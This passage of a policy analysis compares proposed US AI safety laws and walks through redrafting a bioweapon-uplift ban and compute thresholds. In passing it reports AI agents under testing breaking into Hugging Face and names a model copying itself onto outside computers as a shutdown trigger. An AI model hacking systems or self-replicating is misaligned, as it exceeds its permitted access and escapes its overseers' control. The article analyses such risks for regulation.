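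| AI Threat Prevention Act | Independent testers | A ban on the most dangerous systems |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A government decision, if the risk is imminent and above the harm floor |

One important difference among these proposals is what happens when officials do nothing. Under the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced, a covered model stays off the market until someone approves it, so a slow regulator holds back harmless models. If the regulator instead has a power to block, models come out unless it objects, and delay lets dangerous ones through. Congress could require a decision within, say, 90 days and treat silence as approval, but then a slow regulator would let dangerous models through under a MONITOR-style licence too.

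Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR would in effect put the Trump administration's current approach into law. That could be an improvement even for companies that dislike licensing, because they could at least read the requirements. Hashim and colleagues consider the revised FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive of the three because it has no binding federal safety standards. Supporters of the July version saw its restraint as a strength. In a release from Congressman Obernolte's office, Congressman Scott Peters called it a targeted bill that reflected how the technology works.

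### The SAFE AI Act and the pace of progress

The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious of the three and the only one with sponsors from both parties. Celeste Maloy, its Republican sponsor, argues that the builders of the most powerful systems "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide use. Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, promises "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The sponsors also promise due process, and they were still asking experts for comments when they released their outline in November.

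Government evaluators would test models both before a company used them internally and before it released them. A ban that applied only to release would have missed the agents that broke into Hugging Face, since OpenAI was still testing them.

The draft also lets the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. California may seek a similar power. Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) describes recommendations that would let the state cap the development and use of AI that designs its own successor without human input.

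A limit on the growth of capabilities would work better if it were set separately for hacking and biology instead of applied to an overall score. If an overall score could rise by only 10% every six months, a model that became much better at diagnosing cancer could break the limit, while one that improved only at hacking might stay under it because the average would hide the change. A limit on inputs such as compute is easier to check, but it would gradually become less effective as algorithms improved.

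Critics of the SAFE AI Act have two good complaints. The first is that most of it would take effect only after 18 months, a delay Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem. If algorithms still double in efficiency every nine months, developers will by then need only a quarter of the compute to get the same result. The second complaint concerns the Act's emergency power, which would start almost immediately. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a blog post on the federal and Californian plans, asks what evidence would justify a shutdown, who could order it and whether anyone has rehearsed it. Even if nobody can list every emergency in advance, the sponsors could name a few definite triggers, such as a model copying itself onto outside computers, and leave the rest to judgement.

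### Anthropic's draft

An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the company's draft contains "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", and that Anthropic had been advocating them since June. AI safety advocates have widely criticised the draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and says it would arguably make dangerous models legally harder to stop than they are now.

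The draft mostly protects against wrongful shutdowns. In June the Commerce Department stopped two models without having to show that 50 people were in danger. A stated minimum like that would have given Anthropic a specific claim to dispute, but it would also prevent officials from acting on a serious suspicion they couldn't yet prove.

Another weakness of the draft's testing system is that companies could pay their own evaluators, who would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The draft forbids payment that depends on the results, but it would be harder to stop a company from hiring a more lenient evaluator the following year.

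### Should states be able to go further?

Anthropic's draft would override some state AI laws, while none of the three bills in Congress would override stronger ones, which is a recent change. Bullock (2026) called an earlier federal proposal, the Great American AI Act, the best framework so far in *Congress Should Do Something*, but judged it harmful overall as written because it would override state laws so broadly. Stan (2026) described a September Senate draft with a similar override in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators' negotiations had stalled.

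If a federal law overrides state laws, its under-inclusion does more harm, because no state can cover what Congress missed. Jacobs therefore calls her bill "a floor – not a ceiling". Without an override, over-inclusion can add up across states. A company that sells one model nationwide has to satisfy the strictest state on every point, even if each state's law is reasonable by itself. For rare catastrophes, missing a danger is a bigger worry than banning too much, so the bills in Congress seem right to leave state laws in place.

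### Outright bans

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence itself. Their bill, summarised in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would cover any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. People who tried to get around the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, similar to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

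The definition includes a system that "can easily be modified" to have these abilities. Without those words, a developer could stop one round of fine-tuning before a system gained the abilities and claim to have obeyed the law. But the definition is already very broad. Leading chatbots match most people at programming, translation, mathematics and many other tasks, so a literal reading might ban them now. Because the penalty is prison, developers would stay well clear of anything the unclear definition might cover. Supporters may want this safety margin, but they would do better to state it openly. Otherwise, judges may narrow the definition to exempt ordinary chatbots in a way that also exempts other systems.

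### Redrafting a ban in five steps

Suppose a legislator proposes this rule:

> No one may release a model capable of assisting in making a biological weapon.

It would ban almost every chatbot, since any model that can explain how bacteria grow can assist a little. Adding a comparison and a harm floor gives the ban a sensible target:

> No one may release a model that at least triples a person's chance of making a biological weapon able to kill more than 50 people, compared with having no AI.

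The rule now spares the model that repeats a library textbook. But nobody can apply it directly, because researchers can't let volunteers build weapons and count how many succeed. The second step gives developers something they can check:

> A model meets this description if it scores above the limit in the regulator's published tests. Before release, developers must submit for testing any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and any model trained mainly on biological data with more than 10^23 FLOP.

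This deals with the model whose uplift trial was inconclusive, since a test score is a definite fact. The lower threshold catches many specialised design tools that a rule for chatbots would miss. But the test is a proxy, and a model may answer virology questions brilliantly without helping anyone at a laboratory bench. The third step lets its developer prove that:

> The developer may still release the model if a controlled trial shows, with 95% confidence, that it less than triples people's success at harmless laboratory tasks.

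The models in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial would have passed, because the interval for their effect ended at 2.62. If the threshold had been a doubling, the same evidence would have kept them off the market. The new gap is that a developer will choose the trial its model is most likely to pass, so the regulator would have to choose the tasks. A laboratory trial doesn't measure performance on computer-based biology problems, for example, and models of the same generation made novices about four times as accurate on those.

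So far the rule does nothing about a small firm's open-weight model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The fourth step reaches it:

> The regulator may order tests of any other model, including a distilled or modified one, if it gives the developer written reasons. The developer must withhold the model during the tests, for up to 60 days unless a court allows longer.

The time limit and the written reasons guard against another order like the one in June. Small developers lose some certainty. The regulator also has to hear about a model before its release, because an order can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

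The fifth step is for the vaccine laboratory, which would otherwise lose its best tool:

> Institutions with a licence from the regulator may use a banned model on its developer's servers.

A dishonest scientist at a licensed institution could now get help that is banned for everyone else. That is probably less dangerous than public release, as long as the developer keeps records of what licensed users ask and somebody reads them.

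### Do the exceptions destroy the bright line?

The ban has grown from 14 words to about 150. Someone who wanted a red line could fairly complain that every clause gives a company's lawyers something to argue about, and that the rule has turned back into a standard.

As Kaplow observed, a rule can run to fifty pages without becoming a standard. A developer can check its training compute, its test score, its trial results and a customer's licence without guessing what a judge will think. Choosing the tests, setting the limit, granting licences and deciding which smaller models to examine all take judgement. The regulator makes most of those decisions in advance, and there are few enough that it can make them carefully.

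The complaint is stronger when it concerns companies pressuring the regulator. A company that wanted to change the 14-word version would have to ask Congress, but under the longer version it can ask the regulator to raise the limit slightly, shortly before a model worth billions of dollars is due for release. The rule could guard against this by stating that no change applies to models already in testing. Legislators could also keep a short ban, without exceptions, on conduct that nobody has a good reason to engage in, such as deliberately training a model to design weapons for terrorists. The longer version is for the much harder case of a useful model that happens to be dangerous.

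### Updating powers that officials misuse or ignore

A power to update a rule helps only if officials use it. American officials repeatedly overlooked an outdated figure in the supercomputer rules, and as of April 2026 the European Commission hadn't committed to revising its compute threshold. A duty to explain decisions may not be enough either, since GAO found that the White House kept sending Congress incomplete justifications for new supercomputer limits.

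In 1984, Congress took a tougher approach to hazardous waste. It told the Environmental Protection Agency to write treatment standards by fixed dates. If the agency missed the final deadline, the law would automatically ban dumping the remaining waste on land. This gave industry a strong reason to want the standards finished. The agency issued the last major set in May 1990, when the deadline arrived.

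An AI law could have a similar default, but legislators would first have to decide which way the threshold should move. If the law is meant to watch the leading models, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP should rise with the largest training runs, and at 4.6 times a year it would reach about 10^27 in three years. A law meant to keep a fixed level of dangerous ability away from the public should instead lower the threshold as algorithms improve. Halving it every nine months would bring it to about 6 × 10^23 over the same period, less than 1/1,500 of the other figure. A power to "update the threshold" with no stated purpose would leave the choice of direction to whoever lobbies hardest.

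Companies will usually lobby for a higher threshold. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have made that easier, because it let an official raise the thresholds but never lower them. A better clause would allow changes in both directions, require published reasons and let outside scientists force a review. That last power goes a little further than the alerts the EU's scientific panel can send. Keeping state laws in place also helps, because if companies persuade a federal regulator to set the threshold too high, California can still set a lower one.
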